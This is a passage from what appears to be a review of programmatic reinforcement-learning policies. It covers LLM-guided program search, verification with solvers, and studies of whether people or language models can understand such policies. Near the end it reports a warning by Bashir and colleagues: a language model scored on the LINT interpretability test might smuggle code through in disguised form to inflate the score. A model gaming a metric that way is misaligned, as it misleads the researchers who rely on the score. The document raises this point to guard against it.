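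A diagnosis can also be ambiguous. In one of Wang's examples, a lander switches off its main engine at a height of about 0.2 and crashes. The critic suggests lowering the threshold for "main engine activation" to below 0.1. This presumably means the engine should keep firing until 0.1, but an actor could write a program that starts the engine only below that height, which would make the problem worse.

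The critic sped up the search in Wang's experiments. He gave each method 100 model calls and ten runs per task, with the same model throughout. The table shows the median number of calls before a program solved the task. Acrobot is a two-link pendulum that has to swing its tip above a line.

| Method | Acrobot | Pendulum | Lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFLEX | 13 | 20 | 24 |
| REFLEX without the critic | 28 | 46 | 43 |
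| MLES | 41 | 53 | 49 |

All three methods ended with similar scores on the lander, so the critic saved calls there but did not find a clearly better program. On Acrobot, with only 20 calls, the critic did not help, because the diagnoses take up about 40% of the calls.

Wang also tested whether the critic uses the pictures. On Acrobot, REFLEX reached the target after an average of 5.5 calls with the right image, 9.5 with a blank one, 14.7 with an image of some other program, and 10.3 with no critic. The right image helped, and a wrong one seemed to be worse than having no critic. These numbers are much lower than those in the main experiment on the same task, so the exact values deserve little weight.

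Nobody has checked how many of the critic's diagnoses are correct, but Wang reports that the critic sometimes misjudged which way Acrobot's joints were moving when the two links overlapped in the picture. Even sensible-looking edits often fail. When the actor reused code from the pendulum task in 58 Acrobot programs, 13 improved on their parents and 45 did worse. The search still gained because selection kept the few improvements.

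Hu and colleagues found evidence against splitting the work. In a short, two-generation test, the best program improved by 4.4% when the model saw the image directly, 3.0% when another model first described the image in words, and 1.2% with neither the image nor a description. REFLEX needed fewer calls than MLES, but the two systems also differ in their prompts, selection rules and code library. Neither study settles whether the split itself helps.

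### A critic that worries about missing opponents

*PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a game with an opponent. It evolves programs for Wrestle, in which two round robots try to push each other out of a ring. One language model writes the program, and another reads records of its matches, lists its weaknesses and suggests changes. A program joins the pool of opponents once it wins more than 60% of its matches against the programs already there.

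The published example shows how wrong such feedback can be. The first program won 47% of its matches against an opponent that moved randomly. The critic wrote that this program could not handle several enemies and might be surrounded, although the game has only one opponent. The second program won 55%, which Lv and colleagues call a clear improvement. But they measure win rates over ten matches, so a gap of eight percentage points is less than one win.

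After 20 rounds of improvement, the final program won every match against four opponents. One moved at random, and the other three came from simpler ways of prompting a language model. Lv and colleagues did not test it against a neural policy or a program from ordinary evolution, so the result shows only that repeated revision beats these simpler prompts on this game.

### Did the search help, or did the model already know?

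Four of the systems in this section were tested on the lunar lander, a standard benchmark for years. A language model may have seen descriptions of it, or even solutions, during training. If so, a good program could come largely from the training data rather than from the evolutionary search.

Farmer's study gives some idea of how much the search adds. He ran ten searches on each of six common tasks, and each search had ten generations of 50 programs. The model wrote the first generation from scratch. In later generations, it wrote 40% of the programs by editing a good program, 40% by combining several and 20% from scratch. Farmer chose the best programs by their scores on ten fixed episodes, then tested them on 100 new ones. The table gives the median for the best program in the first and last generations.

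| Task | Score during search | Score on new episodes | Searches that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 → 500 | 500 → 500 | 10 of 10 |
| Mountain car | −120 → −115 | −119 → −107 | 6 of 10 |
| Acrobot | −82 → −75 | −95 → −102 | 3 of 10 |
| Lunar lander | −33 → 258 | −39 → 214 | 6 of 10 |
| BipedalWalker | −40 → −8 | −39 → −8 | 0 of 10 |
| Car racing | 226 → 775 | 207 → 692 | 0 of 10 |

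In all ten CartPole searches, the first generation, which the model wrote before receiving any scores, already contained a perfect program, so later generations could not improve on it. On the lander and the racing track, the programs improved a great deal during the search. On Acrobot, the score rose during the search but fell on new episodes in six of ten searches. The programs may have adapted to the ten fixed episodes, although a decline this small could also be due to chance.

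The language model's knowledge was not enough to produce a good program for BipedalWalker. The best programs scored barely above −8, and the target is 300. The formulas of Deproost and colleagues scored 226, but they were distilled from a trained network.

Farmer acknowledges that his study has no matched baselines. The most useful baseline would be the best of 500 programs written independently by the same model. If this did as well, the selection and editing would be unnecessary. Farmer's "new" programs can't serve as this baseline, because the model was given descriptions and scores of the best programs when it wrote them. Only 1% of these programs made it into the table of the ten best. This suggests that editing matters, though an edit should usually score better than a program written from scratch because it starts from a program that already works.

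### Testing every short program instead

Gumin and colleagues compared a language model with a search that doesn't use one. They built 14 games in continuous space, including pursuit, hiding, dodgeball and football, and one small programming language for all of them. They tested three methods, each with 20 minutes per game. The first was a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, which could write, run and revise programs. The second was the researchers' enumerator, which tests programs in order of length. The third was the agent with the enumerator as a tool.

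A program's score was its worst result over 5 to 50 random levels. The table sets the enumerator's score in each game to 1 and averages over the games.

| Method | Relative score | Programs tested per game |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 0.76 | 539 |
| Enumeration | 1.00 | 1,990,000 |
| Both together | 1.23 | 171,000 |

The enumerator ran on a single laptop processor and beat the agent in 11 of the 14 games. In one game, a mouse has to collect cheese that appears when it presses a button. The enumerator found a program that circles the button until the map is full of cheese and only then collects it, which saves many trips back and forth. The agent missed this strategy. When the researchers showed it the winning program, it mostly explained that it had framed the task too narrowly and explored too little.

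In the combined method, the agent writes a program with a gap in it, for example:

```
if hands_are_empty:
    if am_attacker: go to target
    else: HOLE
else: use item
```

The enumerator then tries every short piece of code that fits the gap and reports the best ones. The agent can keep the structure, change it or ask for longer pieces. This method beat plain enumeration in 12 games, even though the language model used 91% of the time. The model is apparently good at dividing a problem into parts, while the enumerator is better at finding what works within each part.

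The conditions favoured enumeration. Gumin and colleagues designed their language to be compact so that a search could cover it, and the agent had to write in this unfamiliar language instead of Python. In full Python, the number of possible programs would quickly become too large to enumerate. The agent might also have matched enumeration if given more time. Still, the experiment gives both approaches the same time limit, while the other studies here do not give ordinary program search an equal limit. It also uses games the model is less likely to have memorised, though Gumin and colleagues say that the individual behaviours are not new.

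### Can a reader trust the names and comments?

A program with names like `vy` and `angle` and a comment on each rule is easier to follow than −cos(cos(y)). Hu and colleagues showed their programs to 20 graduate students in computer science, who said that they understood the code and that the comments helped. These opinions don't show that the students could have predicted what the car would do.

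The names and comments may also be wrong. Python ignores comments when it runs a program, and renaming a variable consistently doesn't change what the program does. A program with false comments therefore gets the same fitness as one with accurate comments. Suppose a parent program contains this made-up rule:

```
# brake only when falling fast
if vy < -0.5: return MAIN_ENGINE
```

If the model changes −0.5 to −0.05 and the score rises, the search keeps the new program, whether or not the model has updated the comment. The program now brakes at almost any speed, and a reader who relies on an outdated comment will misunderstand what it does. How often this happens is unknown.

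In the example printed in *PolicyEvolve*, the critic recommended replacing the robot's two energy modes with several that depend on the enemy. The model's summary of the new program still describes two modes and is otherwise almost identical to the old summary. Either the model didn't follow the recommendation or the summary is out of date. The example leaves out the code, so a reader can't tell which.

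Indirect evidence suggests that the descriptions contain some useful information. When Hu and colleagues removed the "thoughts" from the prompts, scores fell by about 5% on the lander and 10% on the racing track. Descriptions that were mostly false would probably not have helped the model this much. But the drop also means that the model relies on the descriptions, so a false one may mislead it in later edits.

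Some systems record how each program was developed. Hu and colleagues could trace all the ancestors of their best racing program, and REFLEX stores every diagnosis with the resulting code and its score. A reader can use such a record to find the edit that introduced a strange rule, which is impossible with a network's weights. Although the scores are measured, the reasons are a language model's guesses, so an edit can raise the score for a different reason from the one in the diagnosis. Wang argues that the record separates a misread image from a coding mistake, but this requires someone to compare the diagnosis with the image.

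Longer programs are also harder to read. In the comparison of five Wrestle programs, the winner was also the longest. Lv and colleagues count its length in its favour, as evidence that their system can handle complex code. Guo and colleagues say that their longer search shortened the code from 80 lines to 59, but their table gives 30 to 50 lines for the shorter search. Their metrics also include a measure of how many paths run through the code, but their results give only the number of lines.

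Improving a policy's performance can make it harder to read. Hu and colleagues let the 16 programs in MLES's final population vote on each action, which raised the test score on the lander from 0.82 to 0.90. A reader would then have to follow all 16 programs and count their votes to understand a single decision.

Guo and colleagues say that people can inspect and verify their 59-line program. Readers can inspect it, but the team did not try to verify it formally, whereas Bastani and colleagues proved properties of their decision trees. Farmer claims less for his programs, noting that they are available to read but that this alone doesn't make them interpretable.

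## What can a reader learn from the program, and what not?

The formulas that Deproost and colleagues evolved for SimpleGoal are short, but they have no comments or helpful names, so a reader has to use arithmetic to work out what they do. The paper prints four programs, each with one formula for the horizontal action and one for the vertical, and describes plots of how the agent moves under them. The calculations below are not in the paper, but a reader can repeat them with a calculator.

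### Two programs that are the same function

The second and fourth programs share the horizontal formula −cos(cos(y)). Their vertical formulas, in slightly lighter notation, are:

```
program 2: -abs(cos(max(cos(sqrt(y)), x)))
program 4: -cos(max(cos(sqrt(y)), x))
```

When x and y are between 0 and 1, the square root of y is also between 0 and 1, so its cosine is between 0.54 and 1. The maximum of that cosine and x is in the same range, so the outer cosine is between 0.54 and 0.86. Since this is never negative, `abs` changes nothing, and the two programs are the same function on the whole square.

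The vertical output therefore has the same range as the horizontal one, about −0.86 to −0.54, so the agent moves by 0.054 to 0.086 both left and down at every step. It can't go straight down, straight left or backwards, so it has no way to steer around the forbidden square, where both coordinates are between 0.4 and 0.6. From (0.9, 0.9), it moves like this:

```
(0.9, 0.9) -> (0.819, 0.838) -> (0.740, 0.770)
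           -> (0.665, 0.696) -> (0.593, 0.617) -> (0.524, 0.541)
```

The last position is inside the forbidden square, and the episode ends with a reward of −10. Yet Deproost and colleagues write that these two programs tend to avoid the area, and from some starting points they do. For example, from (0.9, 0.5), the agent moves to (0.836, 0.438) and then (0.774, 0.371), and passes below the square.

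The formulas also show that every start to the left of the forbidden square or below it leads to the goal, provided a wall stops only the part of a step that would cross it. Both coordinates fall at every step, so an agent with either coordinate below 0.4 can never enter the square. Each step lowers each coordinate by at least 0.054, so both fall from 1 to below 0.1 in at most 17 steps, well within the limit of 50. Test episodes could not establish this for every start, because there are infinitely many.

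### The printed formula and the program that ran

Two other remarks about the plots don't fit the printed formulas either. Deproost and colleagues write that under every program but the first, the agent takes larger steps as it gets closer to the goal. Under program 2, however, the step shrinks from 0.102 at (0.9, 0.9) to 0.080 at (0.1, 0.1), which is nearer the goal. They also write that the agent tends to get stuck in the bottom-right corner, apparently under programs 2 and 4, but the printed formula moves the agent 0.054 to the left at every step in that corner.

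CM-GP's smoothing may explain the mismatch, since it adds a random number to every gene and averages ten runs. Before simplification, the horizontal formula of program 2 is:

```
-cos(cos(y)) if abs(±66.3) > 0 else x
```

The condition seems to always hold, so the simplified version drops `else x`. However, the choice of `abs` is partly random, and the paper lists it on the same line as its negated version, `-abs`. If the two are neighbours in the numbering and the gene lies between them, some runs use `-abs`. The condition then fails, and the program returns x, which moves the agent to the right.

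If this happens in 35% of runs, the average horizontal output in the bottom-right corner (x = 1, y = 0) is 0.65 × (−0.54) + 0.35 × 1, which is almost zero, so the agent would get stuck there. From (0.9, 0.9), it would on average move down much faster than left, and its height would fall below 0.4 while x was still about 0.76, so it would miss the forbidden square. At any given height, its steps to the left would also get longer as it approached the left wall.

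This would explain all three observations, at least roughly, but the 35% is a guess chosen to fit them. The paper prints the operators but not the gene values, so a reader can't check the guess. Still, the example shows how a branch that looks dead in the printed program could affect what the agent does.

Such mixtures should be common, because a gene selects the same operator in every run only if it lies exactly halfway between two whole numbers. If gene values were random, each gene would select an operator other than its usual one a quarter of the time. All four operators in the formula above would then run as printed in only about a third of runs (0.75⁴ = 0.32). The true share could be higher, since evolution may have favoured genes that select the same operator more consistently.

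Simplification can introduce differences of its own. The horizontal formula of program 1 is:

```
raw:        -exp(max(-sin(x if trunc(y) > 0 else y), x))
simplified: -exp(x)
```

On the unit square, −sin(...) is never positive and x is never negative, so the maximum is always x and the simplified formula is correct. But the paper gives the simplification for coordinates between −1 and 1. At (−0.5, −0.5), −sin(−0.5) is 0.48, so the raw formula gives −1.62 and the simplified one −0.61. The error is harmless in SimpleGoal, which has no negative coordinates. It would matter to engineers copying such a program into an industrial controller, which is the use Deproost and colleagues have in mind.

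Program 3's horizontal formula also reduces to −exp(x) on the unit square, but the paper's simplified version is as long as the raw one.

An example in the 2024 paper by Kohler and colleagues contains a more obvious error. It shows how to merge two nested tests from a Pong program that either moves the paddle up or leaves it where it is, but the merged version returns "UP" in both cases. This must be a typo, because the full Pong program in the same paper has the correct form. But a reader who relied on the example would expect the paddle to move only up.

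### What the text leaves open

Even when the printed program is the one that runs, it determines only the action for each input. What happens next depends on things outside the program.

A reader needs to know how the environment treats actions beyond its limits to tell how the agent will move. Actions in SimpleGoal range from −1 to 1, but in program 1, −exp(x) lies between −2.72 and −1. If the environment cuts off anything beyond the limit, the agent always moves left at full speed and the exponential has no effect. If it doesn't, the agent moves more than twice as fast on the right side of the square as on the left. The vertical output of program 3 also exceeds the limit, going as low as −20.

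The path that results from single actions can also be hard to foresee. The vertical formula of program 1 is −cos((x + 2y)·x·y). At (0.9, 0.9) it gives +0.58, so the agent first moves up, away from the goal. It then travels along the top wall and passes above the forbidden square. According to Deproost and colleagues, this program tends to enter the square from the right. It does so when it starts from (0.7, 0.6), but it is safe from the corner where program 2 crashes. To find this out, a reader has to simulate the environment by hand, step by step.

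The inputs can be opaque as well. A rule such as `if Ball.x <= 0.05` only makes sense if something has turned the screen image into the ball's coordinates. Kohler and colleagues took the coordinates from the game's memory with a tool called OCAtari. On a real machine, a neural network would often do this, and a mistake in that network would change the action while the program stayed the same. The list of inputs may also be incomplete. Kohler and colleagues point out that if it leaves out the oxygen bar in the submarine game Seaquest, the agent cannot learn to come up for air. In Ms. Pac-Man, some extraction methods leave out the walls of the maze because they treat them as background.

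Sometimes the opaque part is at the other end, as in Qiu and Zhu's maze program, where neural controllers move the robot's legs.

### Faults that reading exposed

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball, so its paddle is nearly always at the ball's height. Kohler and colleagues report a 99.9% correlation between the two heights. An agent can therefore play well by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

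In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that a high-scoring neural agent depended on seeing its opponent. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a decision, had suggested that the agent had sensible reasons for its moves. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible while leaving it in the game, the agent failed even to catch the ball.

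The researchers found the shortcut with their own agents, called SCoBots, which choose actions in readable stages. The first stage lists the objects on the screen and their positions. The second computes relations between them, such as the vertical distance from the player's paddle to the ball. A small neural network then learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers distil it into a decision tree. The tree shows which relations the agent uses, and those involving the opponent stood out. To fix the fault, a person deletes the distance between the two paddles from the list of relations and retrains the agent, so it has to rely on the ball.

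A test that hides the opponent also exposes the fault, and nobody has to read a program to run it. But a tester would be unlikely to think of that test without some reason to suspect the fault. The tree was useful here because it showed what to test.

Kohler and colleagues repaired the same fault by editing a program directly. Their Pong policy is a tree with only a few tests, and one part of it looks like this:

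```
if Ball.x <= 0.05:
    if Enemy.y <= 0.25: LEFT
    else: RIGHT
```

The agent's paddle is on the right, so a small `Ball.x` means the ball is towards the opponent's side. A reader can therefore see both that the agent watches the opponent and when it does so. The action names are less helpful, since in this game RIGHT moves the paddle up and LEFT moves it down.

The researchers replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` and changed nothing else. In the original game, the edited program did as well as before, which is expected because the two values are nearly always equal. In a version where the opponent stands still after returning the ball, the original program did worse, but the edited one kept its performance. Delfosse and colleagues had to retrain their agent to get the same result.

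In Seaquest, the fault came from the reward. According to the game's manual, the player should rescue as many divers as possible, but the game gives the agent no reward for saving a diver, only for killing enemies. The neural policy and the program distilled from it therefore never learned to bring the divers to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one rule at the top of the program:

```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
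```

The edited agent saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, compared with 18.6% before. Further training on the same reward would not have achieved this, because the agent was already doing what it was rewarded for. The reader can also see a possible drawback of the edit. The new rule comes first, so whenever its condition holds, the submarine ignores every other rule, including those that respond to sharks. The rule makes sense if `diver_0` refers to a diver already on board, but the reader can't confirm this from the line alone and has to look elsewhere.

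A third edit improved a program that was simply too weak. In Tennis, no tree of up to 64 nodes matched the network. Kohler and colleagues knew that the player needs a different strategy on each side of the net, so they distilled a separate 32-node program for each side and wrote a rule to switch between them. Together, the two programs did better than a single 64-node tree.

In all three cases, the researchers already knew how the game should be played. A reader who knew less about good play could read the test on `Enemy.y` without noticing anything wrong.

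### Asking a solver for a counterexample

A solver can check a policy without anyone having to find the relevant line. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the solver receives a trained policy and a property that the policy should have, then returns a counterexample, a guarantee that the property holds, or a list of the regions where it fails.

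To prove that −cos(cos(y)) always moves the agent left, a solver would search for a height y between 0 and 1 at which the output is zero or more. If it shows that no such y exists, the property holds for every height in that range. This is a stronger result than testing many values and finding no exception, since an untested value could still be one.

Verma and colleagues used their PROPEL method to find a racing program with the same form as the one they published in 2018. It holds the engine speed at 0.45 when the car is centred and at 0.39 elsewhere. They used the solver Z3 to check that the acceleration is smooth. Z3 proved in 0.49 seconds that if the changes between the last six readings of engine speed add up to less than 0.003, the last two acceleration commands differ by less than 0.63.

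The bound is loose, since a hand calculation with the program's constants gives a largest possible jump of about 0.39. Changes in engine speed contribute up to 0.17, mostly through the derivative term, which multiplies them by 53.39. Switching between the two targets contributes the other 0.22, and this can happen at any moment because the property places no condition on the car's position.

The proof also covers only the program, not the track or the car, so it cannot rule out a crash. PROPEL's programs crashed in 4% to 16% of runs, depending on the track.

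To prove something about outcomes, the solver needs the environment's rules too. Bastani and colleagues wrote these down for a toy version of Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent and the paddle is at the bottom of the screen. The ball, the paddle and the decision tree all follow rules that are linear in pieces, and standard solvers handle such rules well. (Nested cosines do not belong to this class.)

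The property was that the paddle never misses, however long the game lasts. A solver can't check infinitely many steps, so the researchers asked whether a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed time, which is 40 steps for their settings. If it does, the same argument applies to the next 40 steps, and so on. Z3 therefore looked for a starting position from which the ball fails to return in that time.

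The 31-node tree played perfectly in 50 test games but still had a fault. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. Distillation introduced this fault, since the original network did not have it, though the network may have had other faults that nobody found.

Bastani and colleagues examined the counterexample and found a region where the tree took a clearly bad action. They added a rule at the top of the tree to handle that region. As an alternative, they made the paddle slightly longer. With either change, Z3 proved that the controller never loses, and each check took less than five seconds.

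Their other proofs cover less. On cart-pole, a tree with one test kept the pole up in every 200-step trial, but the safety proof covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the equations of motion. For the original Atari version of Pong, the researchers had no model of how the game works, so they could only check robustness. A policy is robust at a given state if small changes to the inputs leave its action unchanged.

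This robustness check took under three seconds per state for a tree of 769 nodes. Reluplex, a solver for neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the same five states and returned no answer within an hour for the fifth. The network was a different policy from the tree, but the gap in speed is large. But robustness is a weak property, since a paddle that always moved up would be perfectly robust.

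### Following a whole region of states

Reachability analysis checks many starting points at once by following a region of states. The printed formulas of program 2 are simple enough to illustrate this. One such region contains all starts with x between 0.8 and 1 and y between 0.35 and 0.45. Each coordinate falls by 0.054 to 0.086 per step, so after one step x is between 0.714 and 0.946 and y is between 0.264 and 0.396. The whole region is then below the forbidden square, and the agent can only move further down, so all of these starts are safe.

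The method can also raise false alarms. After one step from (0.67, 0.46), the same ranges put x between 0.584 and 0.616 and y between 0.374 and 0.406. One corner of this box is inside the forbidden square, so the analysis would report a possible violation, although the agent actually lands safely at (0.608, 0.389). This happens because the box includes positions the agent can't reach. It also includes every position the agent can reach, so a "safe" result is still a proof.

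*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) applies this to decision trees. Each test in a tree checks one variable, so the tree divides a box of states into smaller boxes, each with a single action. *VESPA* moves every small box through the equations of the environment, checks whether any of them has left the safe region, and repeats this for up to 200 steps. The number of boxes can grow quickly, so it discards any box that lies inside another one with the same action.

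On cart-pole, none of the trees with a nearly perfect return passed the safety check for all 200 steps, and for one of them the analysis could confirm only 27 safe steps. The alarm could be false, so that tree would not necessarily fail at step 28. But a reader could not tell from its return that so few steps could be proved safe.

VESPA then uses the counterexamples for training. It traces each violation back several steps, to a region from which the agent might still recover, and starts half of the new training episodes from such regions. On cart-pole, this raised the average number of verified steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7. Two rounds with counterexamples achieved as much as ten rounds of the same training without them.

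The results were better on a version of mountain car with continuous actions, where the car has to reach the top of the hill within 200 steps. In 53 of 60 runs, a tree that had failed the check then passed it for every starting position the environment allows. König and colleagues count the pruned and unpruned versions of a tree as separate runs, so the 60 runs are not independent. The proof applies only to the equations in the simulator. If a real car had a weaker motor than the simulated one, the tree could pass the check and still not get the car to the top.

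## Do people understand these programs when they are tested?

The people who read the programs in the previous section were mostly researchers who had produced them and knew the tasks well. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) complain that papers on program policies, including the 2018 racing-car paper by Verma and colleagues, often just print a program and claim that it is interpretable. They argue that writing a policy as a program doesn't guarantee that it is interpretable, because a neural network is also a program if the language has commands for adding layers and nodes. They suspect that researchers avoid proper tests because of the cost, since participants would have to understand both programming and the task.

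### Predicting what the agent will do next

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, gave 15 people three policies for cart-pole: a decision tree, a simplified neural network, and a decision list (a tree in which a "yes" to any test leads straight to an action). For each policy, participants worked out what the agent would do in five states, then rated how interpretable and usable the policy was.

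The participants gave the tree and the list significantly higher ratings than the network and finished faster with them. But Silva and colleagues report only the ratings and the times, not how many predictions were correct, so fast wrong answers would also have counted in the tree's favour.

The network in this study was also simpler than usual, to make the task easier for participants. The researchers restricted its weights to two values and removed the activation functions, the non-linear steps between layers. Without those steps, a network reduces to one weighted sum per action, however many layers it has. When the participants saw the full network afterwards, they said they would have abandoned the task with that version.

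Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, ran a much larger test and did score the predictions. They recruited 231 people online and showed them a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Each participant watched four eight-second clips and chose the car's next actions from five options. They then answered the same four questions again, this time with an explanation of the car's policy. Everyone received one of four formats:

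- a decision tree
- a program of if-else statements with the same logic as the tree
- a description of the tree in ordinary prose
- a simplified version of that description, with indentation

The participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0.2 to 1. A correct answer added the confidence to their total and a wrong one subtracted it. The final score was the total with the explanation minus the total without it. For example, someone who got two answers right and two wrong without the explanation, all with a confidence of 0.6, had a total of 0. If they then got all four right with the explanation, each with a confidence of 0.8, their final score was 3.2.

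People got about 1.3 more of the four questions right with the tree than with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than with the original prose. Their scores with the tree were 2.5 points higher than with the simplified text. The researchers report a smaller score advantage of 1.4 points for the program. They report no such advantage in the number of correct answers, so part of the 1.4 points may come from changes in confidence.

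A format that helps programmers can make other people's predictions worse, which these averages don't show. People with little experience of computer science scored better with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. One participant called the program "functionally useless", and another said the explanation made them second-guess their first choice.

The study tested a small policy, a tree at most four levels deep. The tree came from a collection of policies that crowd workers had specified by hand, so a person had chosen its tests to make sense. A search that only maximises return doesn't favour tests that make sense, so a reader might find its tests harder to follow even in a tree of the same size.

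### Preferring one explanation and predicting better with another

Participants in Tambwekar and colleagues' study made the best predictions, on average, with the tree, but they rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than either the tree or the program. They also found the program harder to use than any of the other formats.

This matters for how researchers evaluate program policies, since asking people for their opinions takes much less work than testing them. Hu and colleagues' survey of 20 students, for example, collected only opinions.

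People's opinions can also change for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Before the questions, Tambwekar and colleagues showed each participant one of two one-minute videos of the same policy driving the car. In one the car reached the finish line, and in the other it crashed. Participants who saw the car succeed had a more positive attitude towards the system, but they predicted its actions no better.

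Preference still matters because people may ignore an explanation they dislike. Tambwekar and colleagues conclude that systems should adapt the format to the user. But a designer who relies on ratings alone could give a safety inspector the prose when the tree would have helped the inspector make better predictions.

### Judging whether a set of rules is safe

Deciding whether a policy will always behave well is harder than predicting its next action. The closest evidence on this harder task comes from work on formal specifications, rules in a logical language about what a system may do over time. As with program policies, researchers often call these specifications interpretable because they are short and their parts have meanings.

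In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called specifications in languages such as signal temporal logic (STL) interpretable. They found none that had tested the claim on people other than the paper's own authors.

They then ran their own test with 62 participants. Each participant saw a grid for a game of capture the flag and a specification that limits how the blue team's agents may move. To win, blue has to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into a red agent. The participants had to say whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could obey it.

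A made-up specification shows why this is hard:

```
always, from step 0 to step 30: keep away from red agents
at some point before step 20: reach the flag
```

This specification is invalid, although it sounds like a description of a winning plan and many of the plans it permits would win. It never requires the agent to bring the flag home, so an agent that reached the flag and stayed there would obey both rules without winning.

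On average, the participants judged 13.6 of 30 cases correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%, but always answering "valid" would give about 50%, because half of the cases in the pool were valid.

Many participants leaned towards that answer. They were usually right when the specification was valid, but usually wrong when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Mistaking an invalid specification for a valid one is the worst kind of error in a safety check, because the reader approves rules that permit a failure.

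Accuracy did not differ significantly whether participants saw the raw formula, a decision tree, or an English version that translated every symbol. They tended to prefer the English version but did no better with it, so unfamiliar notation can't be the main problem. In an earlier study that Siu and colleagues cite, students on a course about another specification language recognised its symbols 89% of the time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63% of the time.

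Familiarity with formal methods had a weak positive correlation with accuracy (0.28). But the 13 participants who knew the field best were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong, so their confidence would be a poor guide to whether their judgement was reliable.

### Making readers produce examples

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the results by making people work through examples. Their 55 participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid for an agent that has to reach a target within 30 steps while keeping its distance from red players. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

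One group only had to answer, while the other two first had to draw paths on the grid. They needed three winning paths that obeyed the specification to answer "valid", or one losing path that obeyed it to answer "invalid". In one of these two groups, software checked whether each path obeyed the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No paths required | 62% | 20 minutes |
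| Paths without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, although participants who drew paths spent about twice as long on the task. These times and the comparison between groups exclude eight people who gave up. The study covered a single session, and the researchers note that this kind of exercise may need to continue for longer to have an effect.

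The paths participants drew help explain their errors. When a specification was invalid, those who wrongly called it valid had often drawn paths that obeyed it. They understood the rules well enough to find three winning paths but missed a losing one. Participants who correctly called the specification invalid drew paths that obeyed it less often, so some of them probably reached the right answer by finding a losing path that the specification didn't allow.

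These results apply only partly to program policies. A specification allows many plans, whereas a program without randomness picks one action in each state. To check a program from one starting point, a reader only has to follow one path. But checking it from every starting point requires searching many paths for one that goes wrong, as with a specification, and participants struggled most with this kind of search.

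Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could find the edge cases and show them to the reader. Bastani and colleagues used a solver to find counterexamples for their Pong tree, and these would serve the purpose. The reader would then only have to understand a failure the solver had found.

### A language model as the reader

Bashir and colleagues propose a cheaper test, the LINT score (short for "LLM-based interpretability"), in which language models replace the human readers. It works in four steps:

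1. A model receives a program and a description of its language, and explains the program in plain words. It may mention numbers, but it must not go through the code line by line or use programming jargon.
2. Another model checks the explanation for jargon. If it finds any, the first model has to write a new one.
3. A further model receives only the explanation and the description of the language, and tries to rebuild the program. It makes five attempts.
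4. The researchers run the original and the rebuilt programs and measure how similarly they behave, keeping the best of the five results.

For a set of programs, the score is the average of these similarities. The idea is that if a short explanation in ordinary language is enough to recover the behaviour, somebody has understood the program. The ban on line-by-line instructions is essential because, without it, the first model could pass a neural network's weights to the second.

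All the experiments used GPT-4. As a first check, the researchers took ten ordinary C programs, for tasks such as sorting a list, and ten entries from a contest for unreadable code that performed the same tasks. The models rebuilt all the ordinary programs and none of the unreadable ones. But these are extreme cases, and almost any measure of readability should separate them.

The more informative test used policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build bases and fight. The researchers took 20 policies synthesised by a search and 10 written by people, and made each harder to read by adding code that doesn't affect its behaviour. They added 10 lines to the synthesised policies in one version and 23 in another, and 38 and 71 to the human-written ones. The table shows how often the rebuilt policy chose the same action as the original and how often it got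 the same result against a set of opponents.

| Policies and measure | Original | Some useless code | More useless code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesised, same action | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| Synthesised, same result | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 |
| Human-written, same action | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Human-written, same result | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The scores fall as the useless code grows, as Bashir and colleagues predicted. Another synthesised policy picked at random chose the same action as the original 73.3% of the time, partly because so many actions in the game consist of workers collecting resources. With 23 useless lines, the rebuilt policies agreed with the originals 73.2% of the time, no better than a random pick, so the explanation was worthless by this measure.

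This suggests that removing useless code from an evolved program before printing it helps the reader, at least if the reader is GPT-4. A newer model might handle the useless lines better and score higher, although the program would be no easier for a person to read.

A high score also doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. In one of the synthesised policies, each unit attacks any enemy within range. In the printed explanation, a unit with nothing to train instead stays idle and guards the base. The rebuilt program still contained the attack command, perhaps because the model inferred that a guard would attack.

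The rebuilt program also gave worker training a lower priority than the original did. The two programs still behaved alike because the player has only enough resources to train workers early in the game. The programs might behave differently on a map where players start with more resources, and the score would not have revealed this.

Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model's knowledge differs from a human reader's. A model may know strategy games well and understand a policy that would confuse a beginner, or it may fail on an unfamiliar programming language that an expert reads easily. They also advise against using the score as a target for the search, because the first model might then learn to pass on the code in some disguised form, which would raise the score without making anything clearer.

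They consider studies with people the gold standard, but they did not compare their scores with human performance. Their evidence that the score measures interpretability depends on the assumption that useless code makes programs less interpretable. That assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether a person could understand a policy with a score of 0.9 well enough to use it.

### Newer tests, and readers nobody has tested

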